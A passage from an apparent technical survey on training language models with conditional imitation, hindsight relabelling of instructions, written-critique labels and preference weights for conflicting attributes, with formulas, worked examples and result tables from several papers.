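Hindsight Instruction Replay pairs a failed response with an instruction that it does meet, then trains on the pair by reinforcement learning. Such a pair is also a correct demonstration, so a model can learn from it through ordinary supervised training. This simpler approach is called conditional imitation. A developer labels every sampled response with an accurate description, trains the model to write each response when its label is in the prompt, and then prompts the model with the label they want. The developer can use every response, including undesirable ones, because a rude answer labelled as rude still teaches the model what that label means.

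### What the trained model samples

Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, and let $p(c \mid x,y)$ be the probability that a labeller gives this response the label $c$. The labeller can be a program, a judge model or a person. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\; c \sim p}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big].$$

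Training by imitation uses the usual next-token objective with a label added to the prompt. The responses are fixed data and the objective contains no reward, so, unlike a policy gradient method, it doesn't have to estimate how a change to the model would affect the rewards of the responses the model samples.

To see what the model learns, take all the training pairs with one particular label. The objective is highest when the model gives each response a probability equal to its share of those pairs. That share depends on how often the original model writes the response and how often the response earns the label:

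$$\pi^*(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y')}.$$

Suppose the original model writes response A 20% of the time and response B 40% of the time. A always earns the label "polite", and B earns it half the time. A and B then appear equally often among the "polite" pairs, so the trained model writes them equally often when someone asks for politeness. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for labels made of written feedback, but it holds for any kind of label. If every label is either true or false, it reduces to the formula given earlier for a model that always meets its goal.

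Asking for a label filters the original model's responses, so any response with zero probability under the original model also has zero probability under the formula.

### When no sampled response has both attributes

Suppose the prompt asks for a message to a neighbour about loud music, and the sampled responses are of three kinds:

| Response | Share of samples | Polite | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
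| A: a courteous letter of 150 words | 50% | Yes | No |
| B: "Turn it down." | 30% | No | Yes |
| C: a long rant | 20% | No | No |

After training, a request for "polite" produces A and a request for "short" produces B. For "polite and short", every term is zero, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Luo and colleagues note that their result holds only for feedback that occurs in the data. The model will still respond to a request for both, but the formula can't predict its response.

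The hope is that it writes a fourth response, D: "Hi! Could you turn the music down a bit? Thanks!" Say the original model writes D once in 1,000 attempts, so it never came up in the sample. If the labeller judges the two attributes of a response separately, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(y \mid \text{polite, short}) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi(y \mid \text{polite})\;\pi(y \mid \text{short})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

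This is zero for A, B and C but positive for D, so D gets all the probability. For this to work in practice, the original model must be able to write D, and training must leave D with a small probability under both "polite" and "short", although D was not in the data. This can happen if the model has learned that "polite" means courteous words and "short" means few words. But every polite message it saw was long, so it may instead have learned that polite messages are long. In that case the two labels conflict, and the model may well write A or B.

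Labelling errors make this worse. If a judge wrongly credits a missing attribute 10% of the time, independently for each attribute, some responses will be labelled "polite and short", all of them falsely. By the formula, a request for both would then produce A 61% of the time, B 37% and C 2%.

Luo and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that a language model could combine praise it has seen for different responses, just as an image model can draw a banana surfing on the ocean by combining captions it has seen separately. This is plausible, but they tested their model only with feedback drawn from its training pool, not with new combinations. The dialogue experiments mentioned earlier are more relevant because they did test new combinations, and their results varied widely between methods.

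### Labelling answers as correct or wrong

In 2023, *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* introduced Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, which its authors believed was the first use of hindsight relabelling on language models. The method alternates between sampling and relabelling. In the sampling phase, the model answers training questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", with enough randomness to vary its answers. In the relabelling phase, a script compares each final answer with the known one and changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" if the model's answer is wrong. The model then trains on all the pairs of instructions and answers.

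The method also relabels partial outputs. It picks a random point in an answer, adds the text before that point to the input, and trains the model to write the remaining text under an instruction that fits it. One answer can therefore provide several training examples. Removing this step lowered accuracy on a logic task with three objects from 91.7% to 75.0%, but made little or no difference on two other tasks.

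There is a risk that the model ignores the instruction and gives the same answer either way. To discourage this, the method adds a contrastive loss. For a batch of $n$ examples, let $P_{ik}$ be the log-probability of output $i$ given the question and instruction of example $k$. The loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp(P_{ii})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(P_{ik})}.$$

The loss is low when each output is much more probable with its own question and instruction than with those of the other examples in the batch. In a batch of two, an output with a probability of 0.6 with either example's input contributes 0.69 to the loss. If its probability with the other example's input falls to 0.1, it contributes 0.15. The published ablations don't remove this loss, so it is hard to say how much the loss helps.

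The researchers tested the method on 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench with FLAN-T5-Large, a small Google model. They report gains of 11.2% and 32.6% over two baselines. These are percentage points, and the smaller gain is over Final-Answer RL, which imitates only correct answers. The larger is over PPO. Averaging the published results gives slightly different gains of 11.5 and 33.0 points:

| Training | Average accuracy on the 12 tasks |
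|---|---|
| None | 26.8% |
| PPO | 34.7% |
| Final-Answer RL | 56.2% |
| Supervised training on the correct answers | 64.1% |
| Hindsight Instruction Relabeling | 67.7% |

Final-Answer RL used the same code and settings and differed only in discarding wrong answers, so the gap of about 11 points is a fairly direct estimate of how much those answers contributed. About three quarters of the gap comes from three tasks. In one of these, tracking seven objects as people swap them, a smaller version of the model scored 68.3% and the larger one 42.6%, so individual results probably vary a lot between runs. The comparison with PPO is less informative because PPO's settings list only two trainable layers and the researchers tuned it on a single task.

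The experiment shows that training on truthfully labelled failures can help a model succeed. A script supplied the labels and correctness was the only attribute, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works with human feedback or with several attributes.

### Several scores in one prompt

Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning replaces the single verdict with a score for each attribute. SteerLM (2023) used a small set of whole-number scores. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used reward models to score existing responses on attributes such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. It rescaled each score so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average, rounded it to one decimal place, and added it to the prompt. A response might carry the label "helpful 1.3, harmless −0.4".

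Few responses in the dataset had high scores on two conflicting attributes, so the model had few examples of the labels that users would want most. The best available compromises form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. To get more examples near it, the method adds an online stage:

1. The algorithm requests the maximum score on every attribute except one, and a random score on that one.
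2. The model writes 20,000 responses to such requests, and the reward models score them.
3. The algorithm removes any response that falls below a threshold, such as the 70th percentile, on every attribute.
4. The model trains on the remaining responses, labelled with the scores they actually earned, together with similarly filtered responses from the original data.

The third step keeps responses that are excellent on one attribute and terrible on another, which is acceptable because their labels include the terrible score.

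Users give preference weights, which the method converts into scores. With two attributes, any attribute with a weight of at least 0.5 gets the maximum score, and a weight of 0.3 becomes a score 60% of the way from the minimum to the maximum. Equal weights therefore set both scores to the maximum, a combination that may well never have occurred in the data. Even so, this conversion worked better than a simple proportional one, which would convert equal weights to the midpoint of both scales.

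Yang and colleagues compared Rewards-in-Context with two forms of reinforcement learning on Llama 2 7B. One trains a separate model for each weighting of the attributes, and the other, Rewarded Soups, trains one model per attribute and averages their parameters. Rewards-in-Context reached better compromises between attributes than either, both for assistant responses and for summaries of Reddit posts. The first stage alone did fairly well, and the online stage improved on it. However, the reward models that supplied the labels also scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would agree with the scores.

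Yang and colleagues report that the method takes about a tenth of the GPU time of ordinary multi-objective reinforcement learning, 153 hours compared with 1,477. The larger figure covers five separate models, at about 295 hours each, so a developer who needs only one balance between the attributes would save about half the time.

### Written critiques as labels

Luo and colleagues label each response with a whole critique, which can record details that a helpfulness score can't, such as that an answer was correct but repetitive. In their feedback-conditional policy, the critique comes before the instruction, between markers that identify it as the expected feedback, and the model learns to write the response that received it.

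In the offline stage, Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without assistant training, wrote eight answers to each problem. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote critiques of one correct and one wrong answer. In the online stage, the algorithm picks a positive critique from the collected pool and has the model write an answer conditioned on it. GPT-5-nano then critiques the new answer, and the model trains on that answer with the new critique as its label. If the answer is poor, the new label describes it as poor, so the model doesn't learn to give poor answers when conditioned on positive critiques.

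The training objective needs no verifier, numerical scores or data filtering. Luo and colleagues say this of the method as a whole, but in their experiment they discarded problems on which all eight answers were correct or all were wrong, and used numerical scores from GPT-5-nano to decide which critiques counted as positive.

| Training | Maths (five benchmarks) | General reasoning (three benchmarks) |
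|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitation of correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitation of correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Without the online stage, learning from all the critiques was slightly worse than imitating only the correct answers, but with that stage the method matched GRPO. Its leads of 0.3 points over the best competitor are too small to show that it is better. GRPO was also at some disadvantage because it trained on GPT-5-nano's scores, even though maths answers can be checked exactly. However, the feedback-conditional policy reached the same accuracy as GRPO with lower scores from GPT-5-nano, which suggests that it learned less about what the judge scores highly.

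The model clearly learned to use the label. On MATH-500, changing only the critique in the prompt had large effects:

| Critique in the prompt | Accuracy | Answers with code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

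In the third row, the model was given a critique that the answer was correct, but accuracy was almost 15 points lower than in the first row. Code was also common in answers written under the most negative critique, so the model may have associated superfluous code with bad answers. Asking for one attribute seems to have produced others as well, as in the example of the long polite messages to the neighbour. This is a problem for anyone who wants to control several attributes.

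When the pool of positive critiques included praise for concise answers, responses kept getting shorter during the online stage and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which short answers are praised for being concise, and training then makes the model's answers shorter still when it is conditioned on that praise. They removed the critiques that mentioned length. A developer who wants to control length might do better with a label that contains a number, such as "under 80 words", because its meaning stays the same as the responses change.

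The critiques did not need to be especially good to improve results. In a smaller setup, a model trained with casual comments like those of an ordinary user scored 32.8% on maths, compared with 35.3% for one trained with structured reviews and 27.0% for the untrained model.

### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

The main argument for conditional imitation is its simplicity. The developer needs no critic network, baseline, importance ratio or clipping, and every response contributes to training. Labels can also preserve distinctions that a single reward removes. Luo and colleagues point out that a redundant but correct answer and a compact one full of typos might both get a reward of 0.8.

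The main objection is that imitation improves the model less. The formula helps to show when this is true. Luo and colleagues prove that it also describes the best policy for a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is $\log p(c \mid x,y)$ and the penalty for moving away from the original model has strength $\beta = 1$. For other strengths, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

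Suppose two responses are equally common, and raters call one "excellent" 90% of the time and the other 45% of the time. Conditional imitation would produce the better response twice as often as the other, while reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.1$ would produce it $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as often. When every response clearly either meets the goal or doesn't, the label's probability is 0 or 1, which the exponent doesn't change, so a perfectly trained imitator would meet the goal every time. Imitation is therefore inherently weak on attributes that raters disagree about, such as tone, but not on a word limit.

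Sampling again under the desired label overcomes this weakness. Each round multiplies a response's probability by $p(c \mid x,y)$, so ten ideal rounds would have the same effect as $\beta = 0.1$. This may partly explain why the online stage improved the feedback-conditional policy so much. It also makes the method harder to distinguish from reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues note that their online update is the same as a policy gradient in which every response has an advantage of 1. It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in that a bad response gets a different label instead of a negative advantage.

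Whether conditional imitation succeeds depends on several conditions:

- *The desired label has to be in the data, and not too rarely.* As described earlier, few responses meet every constraint in a long list. An online stage can raise their number, but only if the model already does somewhat better when asked for the label.
- *The response has to be the reason for the label.* If success was partly luck, the model learns to imitate lucky responses.
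- *The label has to keep its meaning.* "Concise" failed this condition in the feedback-conditional policy's online stage.
- *Attributes have to vary separately.* Otherwise a request for one attribute also brings whatever usually accompanies it.

The first condition is the most restrictive for prompts with many requirements. Reinforcement learning has the same problem because it also needs successes to reward, but it can use partial credit to move towards a combination that has not appeared yet. A model trained by imitation has to extrapolate to that combination from the examples it was given.

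These conditions follow from the formula and the experiments so far, but they aren't guarantees. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) finds that no formal account yet explains when written feedback makes learning more efficient. It also warns that models trained with critiques in the prompt may learn to follow critiques even when the critiques are wrong.

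### Using critiques to correct mistakes

Much of the 2026 work on written feedback uses critiques differently. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), a critique is information about what went wrong with an attempt, not a goal for the model to aim at. After the model has written an answer, the algorithm puts the critique or error message in the prompt and has the same model recompute the probability of every token it wrote. The advantage of a token is

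$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $f$ is the feedback. Tokens that look worse in the light of the feedback become less probable, and the rest of the answer is largely unaffected. This could in principle penalise only the sentence that breaks a rule, which neither a single reward nor a relabelled goal can do.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the method brought Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It can also learn before the model has succeeded once, when conditional imitation would have no answers labelled "correct" to learn from. For nine very hard problems, Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on its own error messages while it worked on each problem. The model found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling. But the method depends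 on the model's ability to understand its mistakes, and it can do worse than GRPO on weak models. The researchers also leave open whether it works for open-ended writing.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the model revise its answer after reading a critique. The model then trains to produce the revision from the original prompt alone, so it needs no critique later. A revision's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. In a second method, the model instead learns to predict the critiques alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

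| Benchmark | GRPO | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH-500, after training on the DAPO problems | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench (varied writing, out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

A model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques, so some of the improvement may come from the critic's greater knowledge. But access to the critiques alone was not enough. When Song and colleagues used GRPO to train their model on both the first attempt and the revision, its first attempts at the logic puzzles were no better than with ordinary GRPO. Imitating only the successful revisions also did worse than the full method, since the model then learned nothing from failed revisions.

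These results don't fully agree. In HeRL, described earlier, training on revisions under the plain instruction gave erratic results, but Song and colleagues found that it worked well once they removed the importance ratio. Hübotter and colleagues report that training on revised answers is substantially worse than rescoring the original ones. The studies used different models, tasks and kinds of feedback, any of which could explain the disagreement.

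Two other methods use written feedback in similar ways. *MulFeRL* (2026) applies this feedback to failed samples, where a correct-or-wrong reward gives GRPO little or nothing to compare. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains on revisions and also rewards the model for revising well.

Song and colleagues did not include the feedback-conditional policy among their baselines, so it is unclear how much correcting a response improves on labelling it. Correction has an obvious advantage when everyone wants the same thing, such as a right answer. When users want different things, a model trained to write only the corrected version can't offer the alternatives, while one trained on labels can still write a long letter for someone who prefers it.

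## Setting the balance between attributes that conflict

Labels such as "polite" or "under 80 words" work less well for attributes that come in degrees and conflict. A more detailed answer is usually less brief, so a user who wants both has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Preference weights, such as "70% detail, 30% brevity", express this decision as numbers, and a developer can relabel a response by changing the percentages.

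### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

Let $r_k(y)$ be the score of response $y$ on attribute $k$. The weights $w_k$ are never negative and sum to 1, and they combine the scores into a total:

$$R_w(y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(y).$$

The technical name for this is linear scalarisation. Suppose a model has written four answers to the same question, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Response | Detail | Brevity | Total at 80% detail | Total at 60% detail | Total at 20% detail |
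|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

B beats D on both attributes, so D is a bad choice whatever the user wants. No response beats A, B or C on both attributes, so these three form the Pareto front.

A has the highest total when the weight on detail is above 0.6, and B has the highest when it is below 0.6. C never has the highest total, although it is on the front. A graph with detail on the horizontal axis and brevity on the vertical axis shows why. The weights set the angle of a ruler that slides in from the top right, and the first response it touches has the highest total. C lies below the straight line from A to B, so the ruler always reaches A or B first.

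He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, criticise weighted sums for missing such points. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, point out that weights of zero cause a different problem. If brevity has a weight of zero, a needlessly long answer has the same total as a shorter one with equal detail, so the answer chosen may not be on the front.

Missing C matters less if only averages count. A model that writes A half the time and B half the time averages 0.7 for detail and 0.5 for brevity, which is slightly better than C. But a user who wants one moderately detailed answer will still get a long one or a short one.

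### Giving a response the weights it suits

A developer can relabel a response with weights under which it is the best in its group. If the model wrote A for a request of 20% detail, A's total score is only 0.34, but the developer can replay it as an answer to a request for 80% detail. The scores for detail and brevity don't depend on the weights, so the developer only has to recompute the total, without running a judge model again.

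Giving each response the weights that maximise its own total would put all the weight on its highest score, because the total is a weighted average of the scores. D would become a demonstration of 100% detail, although it is the least detailed of the four, and C would get the same label. Hardly any response would be labelled with a balance of attributes, which is what the weights were meant to specify.

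Scoring the attributes on different scales makes this worse. If the judge scored detail out of 10 and brevity out of 1, B would have 5 and 0.8, and even the briefest response would count as a demonstration of detail. Two papers from 2020 solve the problem by comparing each attempt's total with the totals of other attempts under the same weights.

### Ranking an attempt against others

Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, extend hindsight relabelling from goals that an agent reaches or misses to any family of reward functions. After each run $\tau$, the algorithm draws $K$ candidate reward functions at random. For each candidate $z$, it computes what share of the $N$ most recent runs the new run equals or beats:

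$$\hat P(\tau, z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{R(\tau \mid z) \ge R(\tau_j \mid z)\}.$$

It then stores the run twice, once under the candidate with the highest share and once under the original reward function. If several candidates tie, it picks the one where the run did best compared with a value function's prediction.

In the example, A beats the other three responses whenever detail's weight is above 0.6, so it gets a label in that range. D beats only A, and only when detail's weight is below about 0.17, so it would become a poor demonstration of brevity. A developer could avoid this by discarding any response whose best share is too low. C loses to both A and B when detail's weight is between 0.5 and 0.67, so its label would fall outside the range that describes it best. The method has the same difficulty with responses like C as other methods that rely on weighted sums.

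Comparing every run with hundreds of others is slow. A faster version skips the ranking and picks the candidate with the largest gap between the run's total and the value function's prediction. This works only if the predictions are accurate.

Li and colleagues tested both versions on five simulated control problems, with ten random seeds each. In one, the goal for a running robot called HalfCheetah consisted only of weights on forward speed, rotation, height and energy use. Both versions learned faster and reached higher rewards than training without relabelling or with randomly chosen reward functions. At best, the ranking version needed a fifth as many simulator steps as the baselines.

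In another problem, a point had to reach a target while avoiding an imaginary obstacle, so the goal included the positions of both. When the point took a curved path, Hindsight Experience Replay moved the target to the end of the path but left the obstacle where it was. Generalized Hindsight also moved the obstacle to the inside of the curve, which made the detour worthwhile. Similarly, a language model's response could be relabelled with weights that justify its length.

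The researchers also checked the labels directly. They trained an agent fully on this problem, ran it on 1,000 tasks and used each method to estimate the weight on energy use from the agent's behaviour. The ranking version's estimates were fairly close but somewhat noisy. The version that needs less computation was slightly more precise but failed when energy had a large weight. Choosing the highest total gave poor estimates, as the example with A to D would suggest.

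### Relabelling as inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning observes behaviour and infers what reward the agent was trying to maximise. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, show that relabelling is the same problem, since both look for the goal that best explains a finished run. Their method draws a new goal at random, with probability

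$$q(w \mid y) \;\propto\; p(w)\,\exp\big(R_w(y) - \log Z(w)\big), \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{y'} e^{R_w(y')},$$

where $p(w)$ is how common the goal is in advance. This is the formula for text. With a robot, the normalising term $Z(w)$ also has to account for chance in how the environment responds.

$\log Z(w)$ is roughly the total that an ideal model could get under $w$, plus a bonus for variety. Subtracting it shows how good the response is for that goal compared with what is possible.

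Suppose a judge scores detail out of 10 and brevity out of 5, so that A gets 9 and 1, and B gets 5 and 4. To keep the sums short, suppose also that A and B are the only possible responses and that the goal is either pure detail or pure brevity, with equal chances. Without the normaliser, B's scores of 5 and 4 would give it the "detail" label 73% of the time. The normalisers are

$$\log(e^9 + e^5) \approx 9.02 \quad\text{and}\quad \log(e^1 + e^4) \approx 4.05.$$

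After subtraction, B has −4.02 for detail and −0.05 for brevity, so it gets the "brevity" label 98% of the time. A gets the "detail" label 95% of the time.

Adding a constant to every response's score under one goal doesn't change the labels, because the normaliser rises by the same constant, but multiplying the scores does. With the original scores between 0 and 1, B gets the "brevity" label only 62% of the time. A developer therefore has to choose a scale, because scaling the scores up makes the choice of label almost certain and scaling them down makes it almost random.

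Hindsight Experience Replay is a special case of the formula in which the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere except at the goal, so the only possible label is the state the agent reached. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that relabelling with the exact normaliser never moves the data further from the ideal combination of goals and runs. If the agent is already ideal, relabelling changes nothing.

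The algorithm cannot sum over every possible run, so it estimates the normaliser by averaging over the other items in the training batch. (The printed formula leaves out the logarithm of this average, which the derivation requires.) Like Generalized Hindsight, the estimate compares a run with the agent's current behaviour rather than with the best it could do.

The first experiments combined this relabelling with off-policy reinforcement learning. On six goal-reaching tasks, the method learned at least as fast as every alternative, including Hindsight Experience Replay's strategies. When the researchers made rewards much rarer on two of the tasks, only this method learned. It also learned faster than random relabelling or no relabelling on a simulated walker with reward weights on torso height, speed, foot position and effort. Random relabelling was a fairly strong baseline throughout, and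 it beat relabelling with the final state on some goal-reaching tasks.

Eysenbach and colleagues also tested relabelling followed by imitation, which is closer to the conditional imitation used on language models. They collected 1,000 demonstrations from a four-legged robot trained with various reward weights, discarded the weights, and inferred new ones. Imitation with the inferred weights earned much higher rewards than imitation without any labels. In a similar test with HalfCheetah, they added a constant to the reward for one goal. Without the normaliser, that goal dominated the labels and performance fell, while the full method was unaffected. This confirms that the normaliser removes the effect of added constants, but the experiment didn't test multiplying a reward by a constant.

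### Relabelling weights for text

Neither paper used a language model, but both methods would be simple to try on one. A developer could sample six responses to a prompt, score each attribute once, draw 100 sets of weights and rank the six responses under each set. Bradley–Terry scores would be good enough for this, because their unknown constants don't change the order of responses to the same prompt.

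Six responses give only a coarse ranking, though. The labels can also go out of date as the model improves, because "80% detail" means that no better response has been found for those weights. Generalized Hindsight therefore compares each run only with recent ones, and a developer who stores relabelled text would likewise have to update the labels. The model also wrote each response under different weights from those in the new prompt, so reinforcement learning would have the same mismatch as with rewritten instructions.

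### Language models that take weights as input

In recent work, developers instead put the preference weights in the prompt, sample responses and reward each one according to those weights. Multi-Objective Control (He and colleagues) and MAESTRO (Lee and colleagues) both use this method. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that reuses responses under other weights. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reuses experience more fully, but it trains simulated robots.

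| Method | What it trains | Attributes | Does it relabel with better-suited weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Objective Control | Llama models | Helpfulness with humour or harmlessness | No |
| MI-EPO (Xie and colleagues) | Alpaca-7B, Qwen3-8B | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | No, it uses other weights as negative examples |
| MAESTRO | LLaMA-2-7B | The same three, and brevity and faithfulness in summaries | No |
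| LEMUR | Separate policies for simulated robots | For example, speed and energy use | No, but policies with different weights share their data |

Some of these papers use "relabel" in other senses. In Multi-Objective Control, a "re-labeled prompt" is a prompt with the weights added before the model answers. In LEMUR, relabelling means updating the scores of stored steps whenever the reward models change.

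Multi-Objective Control maximises the weighted sum, with a penalty when the model's average scores are too far from the weights themselves:

$$c_1\, w^\top J \;-\; c_2 \max\big(\mathrm{MSE}(\bar r, w) - \phi,\; 0\big).$$

$J$ contains the ordinary training objective for each attribute, $\bar r$ contains the average scores, and $\phi$ is the distance the method tolerates. MSE is the mean squared difference. At every step, the algorithm uses a small calculation to set $c_1$ and $c_2$, seeking an update that improves both parts.

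A toy task shows why the penalty might help. A simulated fisherman can spend his time catching fish or gathering wood. With only a weighted sum, one activity usually dominated, probably because any preference for fish makes it best to fish all day. Adding the penalty kept the results close to the requested balance. But the penalty depends heavily on the scale of the scores. For example, if the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 and the model scores 2 on both attributes, the penalty pulls both scores down.

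He and colleagues compare methods by hypervolume. This is the size of the region of outcomes that at least one of a method's results equals or beats, measured from a fixed poor outcome. If that fixed outcome is zero on both attributes, A and B together have a hypervolume of 0.48, and adding C raises it to 0.52, so hypervolume counts points that a weighted sum misses. For humour and helpfulness, Multi-Objective Control reached 14.2, while its competitors, including Rewards-in-Context and Rewarded Soups, scored between 6.1 and 6.8. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it reached 10.2, while the competitors scored between 8.9 and 9.3.

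Multi-Objective Control had a perfect rank correlation of 1.00 between the requested weights and the balance of scores on both pairs of attributes. Training a separate model for each setting also reached 1.00, so the paper's claim that its model follows the weights better than all the baselines is only partly true. However, that baseline covered only five settings, while Multi-Objective Control covered eleven. Reward models provided all the scores, without any human ratings.

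### Making different weights produce different responses

A model can have the weights in its prompt and still write much the same response whatever they are. Xie and colleagues found this in an earlier method, MO-ODPO, which applies DPO to freshly sampled pairs of responses. Scores for different weights overlapped heavily. Their method, MI-EPO, keeps the DPO training and adds a second loss. It takes a response $y$ that the model wrote under weights $w^+$, draws other weights $w^-$ at random, and minimises

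$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,w^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,w^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,w^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,w^-)}\right).$$

Training adjusts only the second fraction, so the loss makes the response less probable under $w^-$.

This is almost the reverse of hindsight relabelling, and the algorithm never checks whether the response suits the other weights. Suppose the model writes response A when asked for 70% detail, and the algorithm draws 90% as the other weight. A's total is higher at 90% (0.83) than at 70% (0.69), but the loss makes A less probable at 90%. Relabelling would use A as a good example for 90%.

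Even so, the loss helped. Without it, MI-EPO reduces to MO-ODPO, so comparing the two gives a fairly direct estimate of its effect:

| Model and attributes | Hypervolume, without → with | Average weighted total | Spread of scores under the same weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, two attributes | 1.54 → 2.70 | 0.82 → 1.01 | 0.62 → 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, two attributes | 1.68 → 1.98 | 0.64 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.52 |
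| Qwen3-8B, three attributes | 3.12 → 5.84 | 0.27 → 0.35 | 0.47 → 0.44 |

The Alpaca figures amount to a 75% gain in hypervolume, although Xie and colleagues report 68.8%. The improvement was much smaller for Qwen3 with two attributes. An obvious follow-up is to apply the loss only when, under the other weights, the response scores badly compared with the rest of its group.

### Sharing data between different weights

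LEMUR offers indirect evidence that reusing data across weights is worthwhile. It learns a separate reward model from each teacher's comparisons, where one teacher might prefer a fast robot and another an efficient one. It then trains six policies, each with its own weights on the teachers. The policies share one replay buffer, so a run collected for speed can also help train the policy that mostly favors efficiency. LEMUR recomputes the total reward with the weights of the policy being trained and does not search for the weights that best suit each run.

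In tests on HalfCheetah, removing the shared buffer hurt performance more than any other change, while stopping updates to old scores caused only a modest drop. LEMUR's hypervolume was clearly higher than a recent competitor's in one of four environments and about the same in the other three. Most of the feedback came from programs, and in the one test with people, Adikari and colleagues were the teachers themselves. The learning algorithm was off-policy, so a language model trained on its own fresh samples couldn't share data as easily.

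### Choosing which weights to train on

Training a model to accept any weights still requires choosing particular ones to train on. The usual method is to draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random weights that sum to 1. Its settings determine whether the draws cluster near the extremes, cluster near an even balance, or spread uniformly. Lee and colleagues found that no fixed setting worked well in every case. Of the three they tried, the one that favours an even balance was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

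MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training. Its prompts contain requests such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and its objective is

$$\max_\theta \min_\alpha \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\bar R_w(\pi_\theta)\big],$$

where $\bar R_w$ is the average total that the model gets when asked for weights $w$, and $\alpha$ holds the settings of the distribution. The algorithm alternates between two updates. It moves $\alpha$ towards weights where the totals are low, and then trains the model with PPO on weights from the new distribution. To keep an attribute with large scores from dominating the first update, it replaces each score with roughly the share of the batch that the response beats. That batch has only eight responses, so individual adjustments are probably noisy.

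Over five seeds, MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of attributes measured. It trained a single model in 9 GPU hours, compared with 19 for Rewarded Soups, 20 for Rewards-in-Context and 102 for eleven separately trained models, or about 9 each. When the researchers rescored the same responses with reward models that no method had trained on, MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context did far worse. MAESTRO's lead is therefore less likely to have come from exploiting particular reward models.

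The model's ability to follow weights also seems to generalize to other pairs of attributes. After training on one pair, it covered most of the front for another pair when only the prompt changed. Its scores varied over a range four to five times as wide as the original model's with the same prompts.

MAESTRO's rule for finding neglected weights has a weakness that the 2020 papers help to explain. A low total can mean either that the model needs more practice or that no higher total is possible. In the example with four responses, the best possible total is 0.9 for pure detail and 0.8 for pure brevity, but only 0.62 at 60% detail. The algorithm would therefore keep returning to the middle even if the model already wrote the best answer there. Subtracting an estimate of the best achievable total, as the normaliser roughly does, would direct practice to weights where the model can still improve.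 The experiments show no obvious harm from omitting this subtraction, but they don't compare the two rules.

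## Rewarding several attributes without relabelling

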